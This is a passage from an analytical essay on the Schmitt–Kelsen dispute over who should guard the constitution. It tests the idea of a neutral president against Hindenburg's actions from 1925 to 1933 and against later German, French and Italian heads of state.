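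Schmitt gave some ground in 1932. After the decree of July that year removed the Prussian government, Prussia went to the Staatsgerichtshof, the court in Leipzig that dealt with constitutional disputes in the federation. Schmitt, appearing for the Reich, told the judges that their court had a duty to guard the constitution, but only by judicial means, and that the president was its political guardian. On this division of labour, the president would not have to judge whether his own acts were legal. But according to Górnisiewicz, Schmitt also thought that the court should never have ruled on the constitutionality of the decree, so he was not willing to share the guardianship in a case where the president was a party.

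This objection can apply to any president when the dispute is about the powers of the presidency. With emergency powers such disputes become normal, which is why the objection was so damaging to Schmitt's position in 1931.

### The unity of the people

In Schmitt's account, the president stood for the unity of the German people and parliament endangered it. Kelsen wrote that this was no longer an interpretation of the constitution but "the mythology of Ormuzd and Ahriman", the good and evil spirits of ancient Persian religion, presented in legal terms. In his view, every legal decision settles a conflict between interests, either in favour of one side or by a compromise. Calling the result the will of the whole hides who gained and who lost. For example, officials and taxpayers had opposite interests in the decree of December 1930 that cut civil servants' pay, and an appeal to the whole nation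 doesn't settle which of them should bear the cost.

Kelsen also found a contradiction in Schmitt's account of what was wrong with Germany. Schmitt complained that organised groups had captured the state, but he also said that Germany was becoming a "total state", which takes on so many economic and social tasks that no part of society is left outside it. Kelsen objected that if society has disappeared into the state, no social groups remain to capture it. Schmitt tried to avoid this problem by saying that each group seeks to achieve totality within itself, but Kelsen called such a totality a contradiction in terms.

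Schmitt's position on this point is stronger than Kelsen allowed. Kelsen himself explained that Schmitt had confused how much a state does with how many groups decide what it does. A state with very wide tasks can still be a democracy with many parties. Without the claim that society has vanished, Schmitt can consistently complain that the German state was doing more and more while the parties running it could agree on less and less.

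Schmitt's better defence of unity is that majority rule depends on it. People accept losing a vote only if they see themselves and the winners as one people, and on his account many Germans no longer did. He didn't simply take unity for granted, since he wanted the president to save it. This is a serious point, which Kelsen's talk of mythology doesn't answer. But it shows only that a state needs some basic agreement, not that the president knows what the agreement is or can restore it by overruling one of the sides.

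Of the five objections, this one applies most widely. It covers anyone who decides a conflict in the name of the whole people, including a president without emergency powers and judges who claim to speak for the nation's values.

### Why Kelsen preferred a court

Schmitt had argued that a court can't guard the constitution, because whoever settles the meaning of a vague article is making law rather than applying it. Kelsen accepted much of this. He wrote that judging is political because every judgment decides a conflict of interests and leaves the judge some choice. The more discretion a statute gives the judge, the more political the judgment. For Kelsen, legislators and judges differ only in degree, and a constitutional court is more political than any other court.

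Kelsen held that the court's work is still judging. Schmitt had written that adjudication stops where the content of a norm becomes doubtful. Kelsen answered that it only starts there, since without doubtful norms people would go to court only about facts. Schmitt's example was a constitution that protects faculties of theology and a statute that abolishes academies of theology. Someone has to decide whether an academy counts as a faculty, and ordinary courts regularly answer questions of that kind about ordinary statutes.

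Kelsen also argued that Schmitt contradicted himself. Schmitt wanted to keep constitutional disputes away from judges because they would burden and politicise the judiciary, but he also held that deciding them isn't judicial work. Kelsen asked how they could then affect the judiciary at all. Schmitt's worry can still be defended. If people who look like judges decide the country's most bitter political disputes, citizens may come to distrust other judges too, whatever legal scholars call the work.

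If judging and legislating differ only in degree, Kelsen needs another reason to prefer judges. His reason is that an independent court has no share in the power whose limits are in dispute. Its procedure also helps, because two sides argue against each other in public and so bring out the interests that talk of unity hides. Kelsen notes that ancient Athens used such a procedure even for legislation, where an old law had to be accused, as if on trial, before a new one could replace it. A constitutional court can also annul a statute but can't write one, which is why Kelsen called it a negative legislator. In this respect it is closer than Schmitt's president to Constant's king, who could remove ministers but not do their work.

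A 2026 book chapter, *Kelsen's Argument for Constitutional Review*, defends this position against the legal theorist Michel Troper. Troper argues that a law nobody has annulled is valid and so, by Kelsen's own theory, conforms to the constitution, which leaves a court nothing to add. The reply depends on Kelsen's distinction between two senses of "constitution". The material constitution consists of the highest rules that in fact determine which laws stand, and every legal order has one. The formal constitution consists of the rules that ordinary legislation can't change. Suppose the formal constitution forbids the state to make public services depend on religious belief, and parliament passes a law that does so. If nobody can have the law annulled, officials will enforce it and the prohibition will have no effect.

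The argument shows that somebody must be able to annul laws, but not that a court should do it. A president with the right to strike down statutes could also enforce that prohibition. To exclude him, Kelsen needs the rule that no one should judge their own cause. The argument also offers no protection for the constitution against the president's own acts.

The chapter also discusses a tension in Kelsen's theory of democracy. Kelsen defended majority rule because it leaves as few people as possible living under laws they reject. But a constitution that only a larger majority can change lets a minority block what most people want, and a court that enforces it takes the minority's side. Schmitt's phrase "aristocracy of the robe" touches on the same problem. Kelsen answered that having parliament or the president choose the judges is democratic enough. He also argued that democracy is a continuing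 compromise between majority and minority, and that a minority is better placed to get a compromise if it can take the majority to court. These answers are reasonable, but the judges still have the last word over people who didn't elect them.

### What Kelsen conceded

Kelsen wrote that nobody would call a constitutional court an absolutely effective guarantee, and that one might for various reasons prefer to leave doubtful articles to the government or parliament. He would also have understood if scholars had put off the whole debate about guarantees while Weimar's defenders were relying on Article 48.

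He also thought that Schmitt was right to ask how far the power of judges should go. If a constitution requires judges to enforce "liberty", "equality" or "justice" without defining them, it moves power from parliament to a body that may represent quite different political forces. His remedy was to draft the articles a court has to apply as precisely as possible. This concedes a good deal to Schmitt, who had traced the vagueness to compromises between the drafters. If drafters could settle every such question in advance, the constitution would hardly need a guardian.

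Kelsen didn't expect the judges to be free of party loyalties either. In 1929 he had suggested that parliament elect some of them in proportion to the strength of the parties, and that experts fill the remaining seats. He thought open party influence was better than hidden influence, and that it would let the experts concentrate on the law. The objection about party pressure therefore applies to courts too, but Kelsen's answer was to have rival parties represented on the bench, which isn't possible with a single president.

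Kelsen was politically closer to Schmitt than the essay suggests. Górnisiewicz writes that Kelsen supported the efforts to strengthen the president, and guesses that he hoped a strong president might stop the Nazis or prevent a civil war. Kelsen objected to calling such a president neutral and presenting this as if it were a reading of the law.

### Korsch's objection from the left

In his review of Schmitt's book, Korsch agreed with its attack on liberalism and found its account of parliament's decay convincing, but explained the decay differently. As a Marxist, he saw the parties' quarrels as a symptom of class struggle, which no president elected by the whole people could end. He thought the fascist total state would only make that struggle worse, and he accused Schmitt of awaiting that state with the same uncritical hope that liberals had once placed in their constitutional state.

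Korsch found his best evidence in one of Schmitt's own references. Schmitt had mentioned the ephors of Sparta as early guardians of a constitution, and according to his source, their main task was to secure the existing order against a revolt of the Helots, the people the Spartans held in bondage. So a guardian of the constitution also protects whatever injustice the constitution leaves in place. Kelsen came close to this point when he wrote that the total state was a bourgeois ideology that hid how much of the working class opposed the state.

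Schmitt's defenders can fairly object to part of this. Górnisiewicz warns against confusing Schmitt's "total state" of 1931 with later totalitarianism, since Schmitt used the phrase for a democracy that had taken on every social task. Schmitt's advice to the industrialists in 1930 was also cautious. The remark about the Helots is harder to dismiss, but it doesn't favour Kelsen over Schmitt, because a constitutional court also protects the existing order, including its property rights, against people who want to change it.

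### Later verdicts

Vinx takes Schmitt's complaint about parliaments seriously but asks whether the president would do better. Schmitt held that not even a constitutional amendment could abolish the classic liberal rights, yet he let the president disregard them in an emergency. So the rights bind people who want to change the social order by legislation, without protecting them from the executive if they decide to fight it. In Weimar those people were mainly social democrats and communists. Vinx concludes that Schmitt replaced the possible tyranny of a majority with that of a ruler who claims to act for the people.

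Vinx expects Schmitt's admirers to dismiss this by saying that law can't control politics anyway, or that what the people decided when they founded the state should take precedence over the interests of individuals. He therefore adds an argument that a democrat can't dismiss. In Schmitt's theory, the founding decision settles who belongs to the people as well as how they are to live, and those who reject it become enemies. But citizens can't take part in politics as equals if the executive may treat them as enemies whenever it likes. The argument is strong against Schmitt's guardian, but it wouldn't apply to a president who had no power over individuals.

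Schmitt's legal case against the existing court holds up better. The first part of his book, as de Brito describes it, was meant to show that the court provided for in Article 19 of the Weimar constitution was not the constitution's guardian. That court had the narrow task of settling disputes that arose from the federal structure. It met only when it had a case, and it belonged to the ordinary supreme court, whose president chaired it. Nobody could take for granted that it had the power to review what the Reichstag or the government did. Kelsen wrote that, given Article 19, one would expect this court or another to be the guardian, but that is a doubtful reading of the law in force. Even if the constitution made no court its guardian, it doesn't follow that it chose the president, since it may have had no guardian at all.

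Kelsen more or less accepted this after the Prussian case. On 25 October 1932 the court restored the Prussian government to office but let the Reich's commissioners stay. According to the New Rambler Review's *Guarding the Guardians*, the judgment pleased neither Kelsen nor Schmitt. Kelsen criticized the court's reasoning but mostly blamed the constitution for lacking a proper system of constitutional review.

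The legal theorist David Dyzenhaus thinks the judges had a real chance to make a difference. As Górnisiewicz quotes him, a ruling against the decree would have torn apart the "cloak of legality" under which the chancellor, Franz von Papen, and his defence minister, Kurt von Schleicher, were trying to govern by decree. Hitler's claim to have come to power lawfully would then have looked more dubious. This is a good argument for having a court with the courage to rule, although it doesn't show that anyone would have obeyed.

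Górnisiewicz has little faith in either guardian. He thinks a full dictatorship under President Hindenburg probably could not have saved democracy, but might have given Germany and Europe "a shred of a chance". That is the most one can say for Schmitt's president in 1932, and it isn't a defence of his neutrality, because a president who had used emergency powers to keep Hitler out of office would have been taking a side.

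## Did President Hindenburg act as a neutral guardian?

Schmitt argued that a president could stand above the parties because the whole people elected him, for a term longer than any Reichstag's. Paul von Hindenburg held the office from 1925 until his death in 1934. He is a fair test of the theory because Schmitt wrote most of it while Hindenburg was president and defended one of Hindenburg's decrees in court. This is only one case, though, and the depression would have made the job hard for anyone.

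### Two elections with opposite coalitions

In the first round of the 1925 presidential election, nobody won the absolute majority that the law required. Karl Jarres, the candidate of the German Nationalists and the right-wing liberals, came first with 38.8 percent. In the second round, a candidate needed only the most votes. The right replaced Jarres with Hindenburg, a monarchist who had not stood in the first round.

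| Second round | Candidate | Share | Main parties behind him |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1925 | Hindenburg | 48.3% | German Nationalists, right-wing liberals, Bavarian People's Party, Nazis |
| | Wilhelm Marx | 45.3% | Centre (Catholic), Social Democrats, left liberals |
| | Ernst Thälmann | 6.4% | Communists |
| April 1932 | Hindenburg | 53.0% | Social Democrats, Centre, Bavarian People's Party, both liberal parties |
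| | Adolf Hitler | 36.8% | Nazis |
| | Ernst Thälmann | 10.2% | Communists |

Kelsen's remark that sometimes only the largest minority elects the president fits the 1925 election. The Catholic Bavarian People's Party backed the Protestant Hindenburg against the Catholic Marx. Falter (2013), in *The Two Hindenburg Elections of 1925 and 1932*, estimates that about 60 percent of those who had voted for the party's own candidate in the first round followed this advice, or roughly half a million voters. Hindenburg won by about 900,000 votes, so Marx would have become president if those voters had backed him instead. The party's recommendation may well have decided who held an office that was supposed to stand above parties.

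Falter also compared the two elections across 831 counties and groups of counties. In the second round of 1932, Hitler won just under 19 percent of eligible voters in the fifth of these where Hindenburg had done worst in 1925, and more than 45 percent in the fifth where Hindenburg had done best. Hindenburg's own support shifted the other way, rising from 24 to 60 percent of eligible voters in rural Catholic counties that depended mainly on farming. Falter estimates that about half of Hindenburg's 1925 voters chose Hitler in the first round of 1932, and only a fifth stayed with Hindenburg. These voter estimates are inferred from county totals and depend on strong assumptions, but the reversal is clear in the county results themselves.

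Hindenburg owed his second term to his former opponents, and most of his old supporters had left him. Schmitt could have argued that a man elected by opposite camps in turn seemed to belong to neither, but the Social Democrats voted for Hindenburg in 1932 to keep Hitler out, not because they thought him impartial. According to Falter, Hindenburg would rather have led a right-wing ticket or stood as the non-political candidate of the whole people.

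### The fall of Brüning

When the last majority government broke up in March 1930, Hindenburg appointed Heinrich Brüning of the Centre party as chancellor. The president's advisers had wanted a cabinet that excluded the Social Democrats and did not depend on a Reichstag majority. In July the Reichstag used its right to cancel an emergency decree, and Hindenburg dissolved it the same day. Constant had called dissolution an appeal to the people, but Hindenburg issued a revised version of the decree before the election was held.

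After the election that September, Brüning's government reached an awkward balance with the Social Democrats, who would not vote for his laws but helped to defeat motions of no confidence and motions to cancel his decrees. Kolb and Pyta, in *Die Staatsnotstandsplanung unter den Regierungen Papen und Schleicher*, call this a tolerated presidential cabinet. The cabinet pushed the Reichstag aside as far as it could, but could still safely let the Reichstag meet.

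Brüning campaigned hard for Hindenburg's re-election. He lost office on 30 May 1932, seven weeks after the second round, because Hindenburg had withdrawn his support. Vinx writes that the reasons had nothing to do with Brüning's lack of a parliamentary majority. General Kurt von Schleicher, whom The New York Review of Books describes as Hindenburg's closest confidant, had made removing the chancellor one of his goals. Landowners east of the Elbe were also complaining to Hindenburg about the government's plan to take over bankrupt estates there and settle unemployed people on them. How much the complaints influenced Hindenburg is uncertain, but he was a landowner there himself, with an estate at Neudeck in East Prussia.

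Kolb and Pyta stress that Hindenburg's circle had a broader aim, which was to move the government to the right by having the nationalist parties tolerate it instead of the Social Democrats. At first the circle hoped for the Centre's support too. Franz von Papen, the new chancellor, came from the Centre, but the party treated him as a renegade and went into opposition. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag on 4 June, more than two years before its term ended. To win Hitler's toleration, the government also lifted the ban on the SA, the Nazis' paramilitary force. In the election of 31 July the Nazis won 230 of the 608 seats and the Communists 89. Their combined 319 seats were enough to block any government, though the two parties would never form one together.

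Kolb and Pyta conclude that Papen and Hindenburg had staged the emergency themselves by replacing a Reichstag that could still act with one that could not. This counts more heavily against Hindenburg's neutrality than any private motive. Constant's king steps in when the other powers are deadlocked, whereas Hindenburg ended a lawful arrangement that was working, though badly, because he disliked the party it depended on.

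### Prussia against the Reich

The removal of the Prussian government on 20 July 1932 was Hindenburg's most direct use of his powers against one side in a party conflict. Three days earlier, 7,000 Nazis had tried to march through a Communist district of Altona, near Hamburg, and 18 people had died. Papen's government cited the violence as its reason, but Hindenburg had signed the decree on 14 July, three days before the march, leaving the date blank. Vinx adds that Papen's government had helped cause such clashes by lifting the ban on the SA.

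The Prussian ministers had manoeuvred too. Shortly before the April election, their coalition changed the rules so that a new prime minister would need an absolute majority. The coalition then lost its own majority, and the Nazis became the largest party in the state parliament. Nobody could get an absolute majority, so Otto Braun's cabinet stayed on as caretaker. Brüning had already considered sending a federal commissioner to control the Prussian police, partly to keep it out of Nazi hands, and some Prussian ministers did not object in principle. A neutral president might therefore have been justified in taking a limited step. Instead, Papen became commissioner for all of Prussia and dismissed every minister.

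The decree had two legal grounds under Article 48, a breach of duty by Prussia and a threat to public order, but it did not specify which duty Prussia had broken. Vita (2017), in *¿Quién debe ser el guardián de la Constitución?*, reports that Papen justified the decree on the radio that day by accusing Prussia of lacking the political will to fight the Communists.

The Prussian government sued before the Staatsgerichtshof in Leipzig rather than resist by force, and Bavaria and Baden joined the case. On 25 July the court refused to suspend the decree while the case was pending, so the commissioners had been in charge for almost three months when the hearings began in October. The jurist Hermann Heller, who represented the Social Democratic deputies, argued that the decree came out of Papen's bargaining with the Nazis and that the Reich had milder means, such as hearing the Prussian government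 first or sending commissioners to supervise how Prussia carried out federal laws. The Reich's lawyers answered that Prussia was close to civil war and that its government had sided with the Communists against the Nazis.

In his closing statement for the Reich, Schmitt disputed the right of deposed ministers and parliamentary groups to sue, and he treated this seemingly formal question as a political one. He also claimed that the president had defended Prussia's independence, because the real threat to it came from the parties. As Vita reconstructs it, his central argument was that one party can't judge the legality of another, so only a neutral power, the president, could declare a party an enemy of the constitution and deny it an equal chance of winning power. The Social Democrats therefore could not rule on the Nazis.

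The argument has some force, because a Social Democratic minister who restricts Nazi marches also weakens an electoral rival. But the decree transferred that power to Papen's cabinet, which was no more neutral than Braun's, since it needed the Nazis to tolerate it in the Reichstag. Hindenburg could not issue an order without a signature from that cabinet.

The seven judges ruled on 25 October. They rejected the first ground because the Reich had not proved that Prussia had broken any duty. They accepted the second because they thought it obvious that public order had broken down. They found no proof that Papen had acted for the sake of a deal with the Nazis, and left the commissioner's measures to his discretion as long as he kept to the decree. But they did not allow the Reich to remove the ministers for good or take away their right to represent Prussia in the Reichsrat.

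Kelsen published his criticism within weeks. He first argued that the decree violated both the federal and the democratic principles of the constitution by turning a self-governing state into a province. Hindenburg's election by the whole German people did not change this, because the self-government at stake was Prussia's, not the Reich's. This answers Schmitt's argument from popular election on democratic grounds, since a vote of all Germans can't show whom the Prussians want to govern Prussia.

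Kelsen then argued that the judgment contradicted itself and contained at least three different readings of the decree. The judges had called part of the decree unconstitutional in their reasons but not in the ruling, and only a ruling can be enforced. He also denied that a government without its essential functions was still a government. According to Vinx, Kelsen blamed the outcome on undue deference to the president. Under Article 19, the president was responsible for carrying out the court's judgments, so Hindenburg would have had to enforce a ruling against himself.

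The constitutional court that Kelsen wanted might have written a clearer judgment, but it would still have needed someone to enforce it. The New Rambler Review suggests that Kelsen took obedience to courts too much for granted, noting that President Eisenhower had to send troops to Little Rock to enforce American rulings on school desegregation. Schmitt's side of the debate is stronger here, because a court can't protect a constitution against an executive that refuses to obey, and the executive was the defendant in the Prussian case.

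The ruling changed little in Prussia. When Hitler became chancellor, Hermann Göring became a federal commissioner there and gained control of the police. Vinx quotes a joke by Joseph Goebbels that Papen had purged the state of republicans so thoroughly that the Nazis had nothing left to do. The historian Hans Mommsen, whom Vita cites, thinks the ruling at least kept Hindenburg within the constitution afterwards. That is doubtful, because five weeks after the ruling Hindenburg was ready to break the constitution.

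### Refusing Hitler

The best evidence for Hindenburg's neutrality is that he kept Hitler out of the chancellorship for almost six months. After the July election Hitler demanded the post. Schleicher, the defence minister, did not flatly reject the idea, and Papen was willing to offer the vice-chancellorship. Kolb and Pyta show that Hindenburg made the decision himself and had settled on a refusal by 10 August. The reasons he gave were good ones for a guardian of the constitution. Three days later he told Hitler that he could not take responsibility for giving all power to a single party that was so hostile to people who thought differently. He refused again in November, saying that a presidential cabinet under Hitler would turn into a party dictatorship.

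Hindenburg's alternative was also unconstitutional. On 30 August Papen, Schleicher and the interior minister, Wilhelm von Gayl, visited him at Neudeck. He agreed that they could dissolve the new Reichstag and put off elections beyond the sixty days the constitution allowed. On 12 September the Reichstag voted no confidence in Papen by 512 to 42. Hindenburg dissolved it, but the ministers felt so isolated after the vote that most wanted to hold the election on time.

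The plan's supporters had different aims. Papen and Gayl wanted to use the time without a parliament to build a "New State", with an indirect or graded franchise and an upper house to restrain the elected one. The president would have appointed the upper house's members for life. Constant had given his king a similar right to appoint peers, but that king could not suspend elections to gain it. Schleicher cared less about a new constitution than about taming the Nazis and using the SA as a reserve for the army.

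After another election in November, Hindenburg told Papen and Schleicher on 1 December that he would reappoint Papen and give him the powers he needed for a conflict with the Reichstag. The army stopped this because its officers, who had just rehearsed a state of emergency, feared a general strike by left and right together. Schleicher spoke of soldiers with machine guns facing nine tenths of the people. His aide Lieutenant Colonel Eugen Ott reported the results of the exercise to the cabinet on 2 December, and Hindenburg made Schleicher chancellor instead. Kolb and Pyta think the army overestimated the danger, because the Social Democrats and the trade unions would probably not have joined a strike they could not control.

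Schmitt had a part in these plans. Pyta reports that on 13 September, the day after the vote against Papen, Ott consulted him and the jurists Erwin Jacobi and Carl Bilfinger about legal cover for postponing the election. The three professors represented the Reich in Leipzig a month later. Schmitt also came close to another jurist's view that a president could keep a cabinet in office after a vote of no confidence until someone had formed a new one that could govern. Kolb and Pyta cite, in connection with this idea, a paper on how to proceed against the Reichstag that Schleicher's ministers discussed in January 1933. Keeping a defeated cabinet in office would have stretched the constitution less than cancelling elections. West Germany's 1949 constitution adopted a related rule, under which parliament can remove a chancellor only by electing another.

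### Appointing Hitler

Schleicher asked for the postponement. The Weimarer Republik's online timeline *January 1933* records that on 23 January Hindenburg refused to dissolve the Reichstag for him without elections by the constitutional deadline. He had done this for Papen in August and had been ready to do it again in December. There are innocent explanations for the refusal. Schleicher had himself argued in December that the army could not carry out such a policy, and the Social Democrats and the Centre also opposed a postponement. But if Hindenburg's reason had been respect for the sixty-day deadline, he would have refused Papen too.

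By then Hindenburg had other reasons to drop Schleicher. German History in Documents and Images, an online collection of sources, mentions a scandal over eastern landowners' misuse of subsidies and complaints about Schleicher's agricultural policy from the Agrarian League, the big farmers' lobby. The League had supported Hitler against Hindenburg in the previous year's presidential election. Meanwhile Papen had been negotiating with Hitler since 4 January and keeping Hindenburg informed. On 28 January Hindenburg refused Schleicher any dissolution, and Schleicher resigned. Two days later Hindenburg appointed Hitler, with Papen as vice-chancellor, and on 1 February he gave Hitler the dissolution he had denied Schleicher.

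Hindenburg changed his mind about appointing Hitler after his advisers persuaded him that conservative ministers would keep Hitler in check. A defender could say that a neutral head of state should appoint the leader of the largest party, but the Nazis had been the largest party since July and had lost seats in November. Even with the German Nationalists, their partners in the new cabinet, they held fewer than 250 of the 584 seats. The voters had therefore given Hindenburg no new reason to appoint Hitler. German History in Documents and Images also notes that Hindenburg disliked Hitler, whom he called the "Bohemian private", but disliked the Social Democrats and Communists more.

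After the Reichstag building burned on 27 February, Hindenburg signed a decree under Article 48 that suspended all seven basic rights listed in the article. Nazi police immediately used it against the parties of the left. Schmitt had warned in 1932 that a party might use legal means to abolish legality. Vita observes that this happened with the help of the president who was supposed to prevent it.

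### What did Hindenburg want?

An older view, which Vita repeats, presents Hindenburg as old, in poor health and steered by the people around him. Wolfram Pyta's 2007 biography changed that picture. Willms, in *Wer so träge ist, dem gebührt das Vertrauen*, a review of the book, describes Pyta's Hindenburg as the director of the republic's downfall rather than one of its actors. On this account, he knew what he was signing and pursued the lasting aim of national unity. By 1933 he had decided that Hitler was the man to secure it after him. In his testament, quoted in the Rheinischer Merkur (2007), he described 30 January 1933 as the slow ripening of what he had longed for since 1919.

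The same biography also contains the strongest evidence for his impartiality. Reviews in History's *The German Right in the Weimar Republic* reports Pyta's finding that Hindenburg worked with every party except the Communists, though only reluctantly with the Social Democrats, and that the right attacked him for it. He carefully followed the letter of the constitution. Pyta treats the years from 1925 to 1930 as an experiment with a broad national community. Calling Hindenburg neutral in those years is at least defensible. Falter notes that his record until 1930 was far better than liberals and socialists had expected.

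Neither view of Hindenburg makes him an impartial guardian. If his advisers steered him, then unelected people with plans of their own held the neutral power. If Pyta is right, Hindenburg judged the parties by whether they served his cause. Yet Schmitt's definition of neutrality allowed this, as long as the cause was the unity of the state. By that standard, dismissing Brüning, deposing Braun and appointing Hitler could all count as neutral acts if Hindenburg sincerely meant them to unite the nation. The standard therefore gives citizens no protection against a president who is mistaken about what unity requires.

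### What did Schmitt want?

Schmitt's aims in 1932 are harder to establish, because he was a lawyer for the Reich as well as a theorist. He learned of the action against Prussia from the newspapers, and Vita says that he was a little disappointed that nobody had consulted him. Schleicher then insisted on having him on the Reich's legal team. Scholars disagree about whether his ideas influenced events before he joined the team. John McCormick thinks that Schleicher or Papen may have passed them on to Hindenburg, while Schmitt's biographer Joseph Bendersky thinks they only helped to justify decisions afterwards. There is some evidence that Schmitt influenced Papen, who promised in October 1932 to leave the constitution's catalogue of basic rights alone and renew only the forms of political life. Kolb and Pyta suspect that Papen took this division from *Legality and Legitimacy*, which Schmitt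 had published that summer.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bendersky and George Schwab attribute Schmitt's turn to the Nazis in 1933 to ambition and opportunism, and deny that he shared Nazi ideology. David Dyzenhaus and William Scheuerman answer that his hostility to liberal law and his antisemitism had prepared him for it. Both sides can find support in the events of 1932. The emergency plans would have kept Hitler from power, which supports Bendersky. But Vita notes that in court and in print Schmitt described the danger as the Communists, not a Nazi dictatorship.

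The French constitutional scholar Olivier Beaud takes a position between them, which he first set out in a 1996 book. He returned to it in *Carl Schmitt face à Weimar de la Verfassungslehre au Hüter der Verfassung* (2015), partly to answer critics of his earlier work. He holds that Schmitt did everything he could to stop the Nazis from taking power, so his conversion in April 1933 was an opportunistic about-face. But Beaud rejects the picture of Schmitt as a misunderstood saviour of the republic. He argues that Schmitt wanted to save an authoritarian system headed by the president, which Beaud calls a "counter-constitution", rather than parliamentary democracy.

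Beaud's reading fits the evidence best because it explains how Schmitt could oppose Hitler and still defend the decree against Prussia. It may also explain why the change in 1933 came so easily. Schmitt had made the president the defender of the constitution, so when the president appointed Hitler, nobody else had the standing to object under Schmitt's theory.

Schmitt adjusted within weeks. The Enabling Act of March 1933 let Hitler's cabinet make laws without the Reichstag. Mehring's *Die „Ehre Preußens“ in der „legalen Revolution“* describes the session that passed it as a simulated national assembly, which the Nazis staged against the one in Weimar. Schmitt treated the act as a provisional constitution. In early April he helped to draft a law that placed Reich governors over the states. This did permanently to all the states what the court in Leipzig had refused to allow in Prussia. On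 1 May he joined the Nazi party.

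## Do heads of state stay above party politics today?

West Germany's 1949 constitution, the Basic Law, gave the new federal president hardly any of the powers that Hindenburg had used. He can't rule by decree, and he can dissolve the Bundestag, the elected chamber, only in two narrow cases. He is elected by the members of the Bundestag and an equal number of delegates from the states, not by popular vote. The Basic Law also left disputes about the constitution to a court, much as Kelsen had proposed.

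Charles de Gaulle had watched the French state collapse in 1940 and thought it needed a stronger head, above the parties. Article 5 of the French constitution of 1958 makes the president responsible for ensuring, "by his arbitration", that the public authorities function properly. The French word, *arbitrage*, can mean refereeing between other people or making the final choice oneself, and de Gaulle behaved as if it meant the second. In 1962 he called a referendum on electing the president directly, without the parliamentary vote that the article on amendments required. The National Assembly voted out his prime minister, Georges Pompidou. De Gaulle dissolved the Assembly, won both the referendum and the election, and reappointed Pompidou. Constant would have liked the appeal to the voters, but de Gaulle was settling a dispute he had started himself.

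Italians often call their president a guarantor. The Portuguese constitution of 1976, written after nearly half a century of dictatorship, expressly requires the president to guarantee the proper working of the democratic institutions.

| | Who elects the president | Dissolving parliament | Emergency powers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy (1948) | Both houses and regional delegates, for seven years | After consulting the speakers, and normally not in his last six months | None of his own |
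| Germany (1949) | Bundestag and state delegates, for five years | Only if no candidate for chancellor wins an absolute majority, or if a chancellor loses a confidence vote and asks for an election | Only at the government's request and with the consent of the states' chamber. Never used |
| France (1958) | The voters since 1965, now for five years | After consulting the prime minister and the speakers, at most once a year | Article 16 allows whatever measures a grave crisis requires |
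| Portugal (1976) | The voters, for five years | After consulting the parties and the Council of State, but not in the six months after a parliamentary election or in his own last six months | Can declare a state of emergency if parliament authorises it |

Under Article 48 of the Weimar constitution, Hindenburg could dissolve the Reichstag and govern by emergency decree. Article 16 of the French constitution also gives the president emergency powers, but parliament sits throughout the emergency, and the president can't dissolve the National Assembly until the emergency is over. De Gaulle used the article once, for five months in 1961, after generals in Algiers rebelled.

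### The president and the "nutcases"

The German president has little power beyond speech, so disputes about his neutrality are mostly about what he says. In August 2013, a few weeks before a federal election, President Joachim Gauck spoke to vocational students in Berlin. Supporters of the National Democratic Party (NPD), a small far-right party, had been protesting against a shelter for asylum seekers elsewhere in the city. Gauck told the students that the country needed citizens who would take to the streets and "show the nutcases their limits". The NPD sued him for interfering in the campaign, but the Federal Constitutional Court (2014) ruled against it.

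The judges reasoned that the president is supposed to embody the unity of the state and hold the community together, and that he can't do this unless he is free to name dangers and the people he thinks responsible for them. Convention expects him to keep some distance from the parties, but not to be politically indifferent. He doesn't compete with them for votes, and he lacks the government's means of running information campaigns. So judges don't review how closely he follows the idea of a "neutral Federal President", and a party can win against him only if he evidently neglects the task of integration and takes sides arbitrarily. The judges found that Gauck had not done this, since he had applied the word to people who had learned nothing from National Socialism and had said at the outset that he considered even tearing down posters unacceptable.

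The court is stricter with members of the government than with the president. According to *Freedom of Speech for Public Officials*, the court held in December 2014 that the president's standard doesn't apply to them. The Federal Constitutional Court (2018) later found that the education minister, Johanna Wanka, had violated the rights of the Alternative for Germany (AfD) by publishing a press release against it on her ministry's website.

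This division is sensible, because a president who can't dissolve parliament at will or cut off anyone's funds can do a party only limited harm. But the test is lax, since almost any president who connects his remark to the defence of democracy will pass it. "The common good" is also close to the standard by which Schmitt let a president act against one side and still count as neutral. The German president can be accepted as neutral under such a standard because he has only words to use. The NPD was also an easy target, with 1.3 percent of the vote in 2013. The AfD won almost 21 percent in 2025, and a president who talked about its supporters as Gauck talked about the NPD's would find it hard to claim that he was holding the community together.

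### The Italian president refuses a minister

Sergio Mattarella, Italy's president, could do more than speak, because the president appoints the ministers whom the prime minister proposes. After the Italian election of March 2018, the Five Star Movement and the League, two populist parties that had campaigned against each other, agreed to govern together under Giuseppe Conte, a law professor with no seat in parliament. On 27 May Mattarella accepted all of Conte's nominees except the economist Paolo Savona, the parties' choice for economy minister. The parties refused to replace Savona, and Conte gave up trying to form a government. CNN's *Italy's populists are blocked as 'political referee' waves the red card* (2018) describes Mattarella as a model of restraint until that night.

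He explained himself in a televised statement published by the presidential office (Quirinale, 2018). The president, he said, acts as a guarantor when appointing ministers and takes orders from nobody. He had asked for a politician from the majority who would not be seen as promoting an exit from the euro. He said doubts about the currency were already pushing up the cost of the state's debt and threatening savings and mortgages. If Italians wanted to discuss leaving the euro, they should do so openly, he added, and the subject had not come up in the campaign.

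Part of this fits Constant's account of neutral power. Mattarella did not impose a minister of his own and would have accepted someone else with the coalition's politics. The constitutional lawyers Tega and Massa (2018) point out in *Why the Italian President's Decision was Legitimate* that he had suggested a senior member of parliament from the same majority, or Conte himself. Villone, in *Blocking Paolo Savona was a costly mistake*, grants that earlier presidents had opposed particular names, but argues that what matters is their reasons for doing so.

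Mattarella gave two kinds of reasons, and only one suits an arbiter. If neither party had asked the voters about the euro, a president could fairly insist that they not settle the matter through an appointment. But voters elect governments to weigh matters such as the cost of borrowing. If the coalition thought that risk worth taking, it had lost an argument about economic policy to a president who was not supposed to take part in it. Two days later, il manifesto's *Mattarella tried to prevent an economic backlash. The result was far worse* found that one part of the country was treating the president as its standard-bearer and another as its enemy.

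The dispute ended quickly, though. Luigi Di Maio, the Five Star leader, threatened to impeach Mattarella and then dropped the idea. Mattarella asked Carlo Cottarelli, a former official of the International Monetary Fund, to form a stopgap government, but the two parties proposed a new list of ministers. On 1 June Conte took office with another economist, Giovanni Tria, at the economy ministry and Savona in charge of European affairs. In 2022 both parties voted to give Mattarella a second term, so they probably no longer saw him as an opponent.

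### What comparisons between countries show

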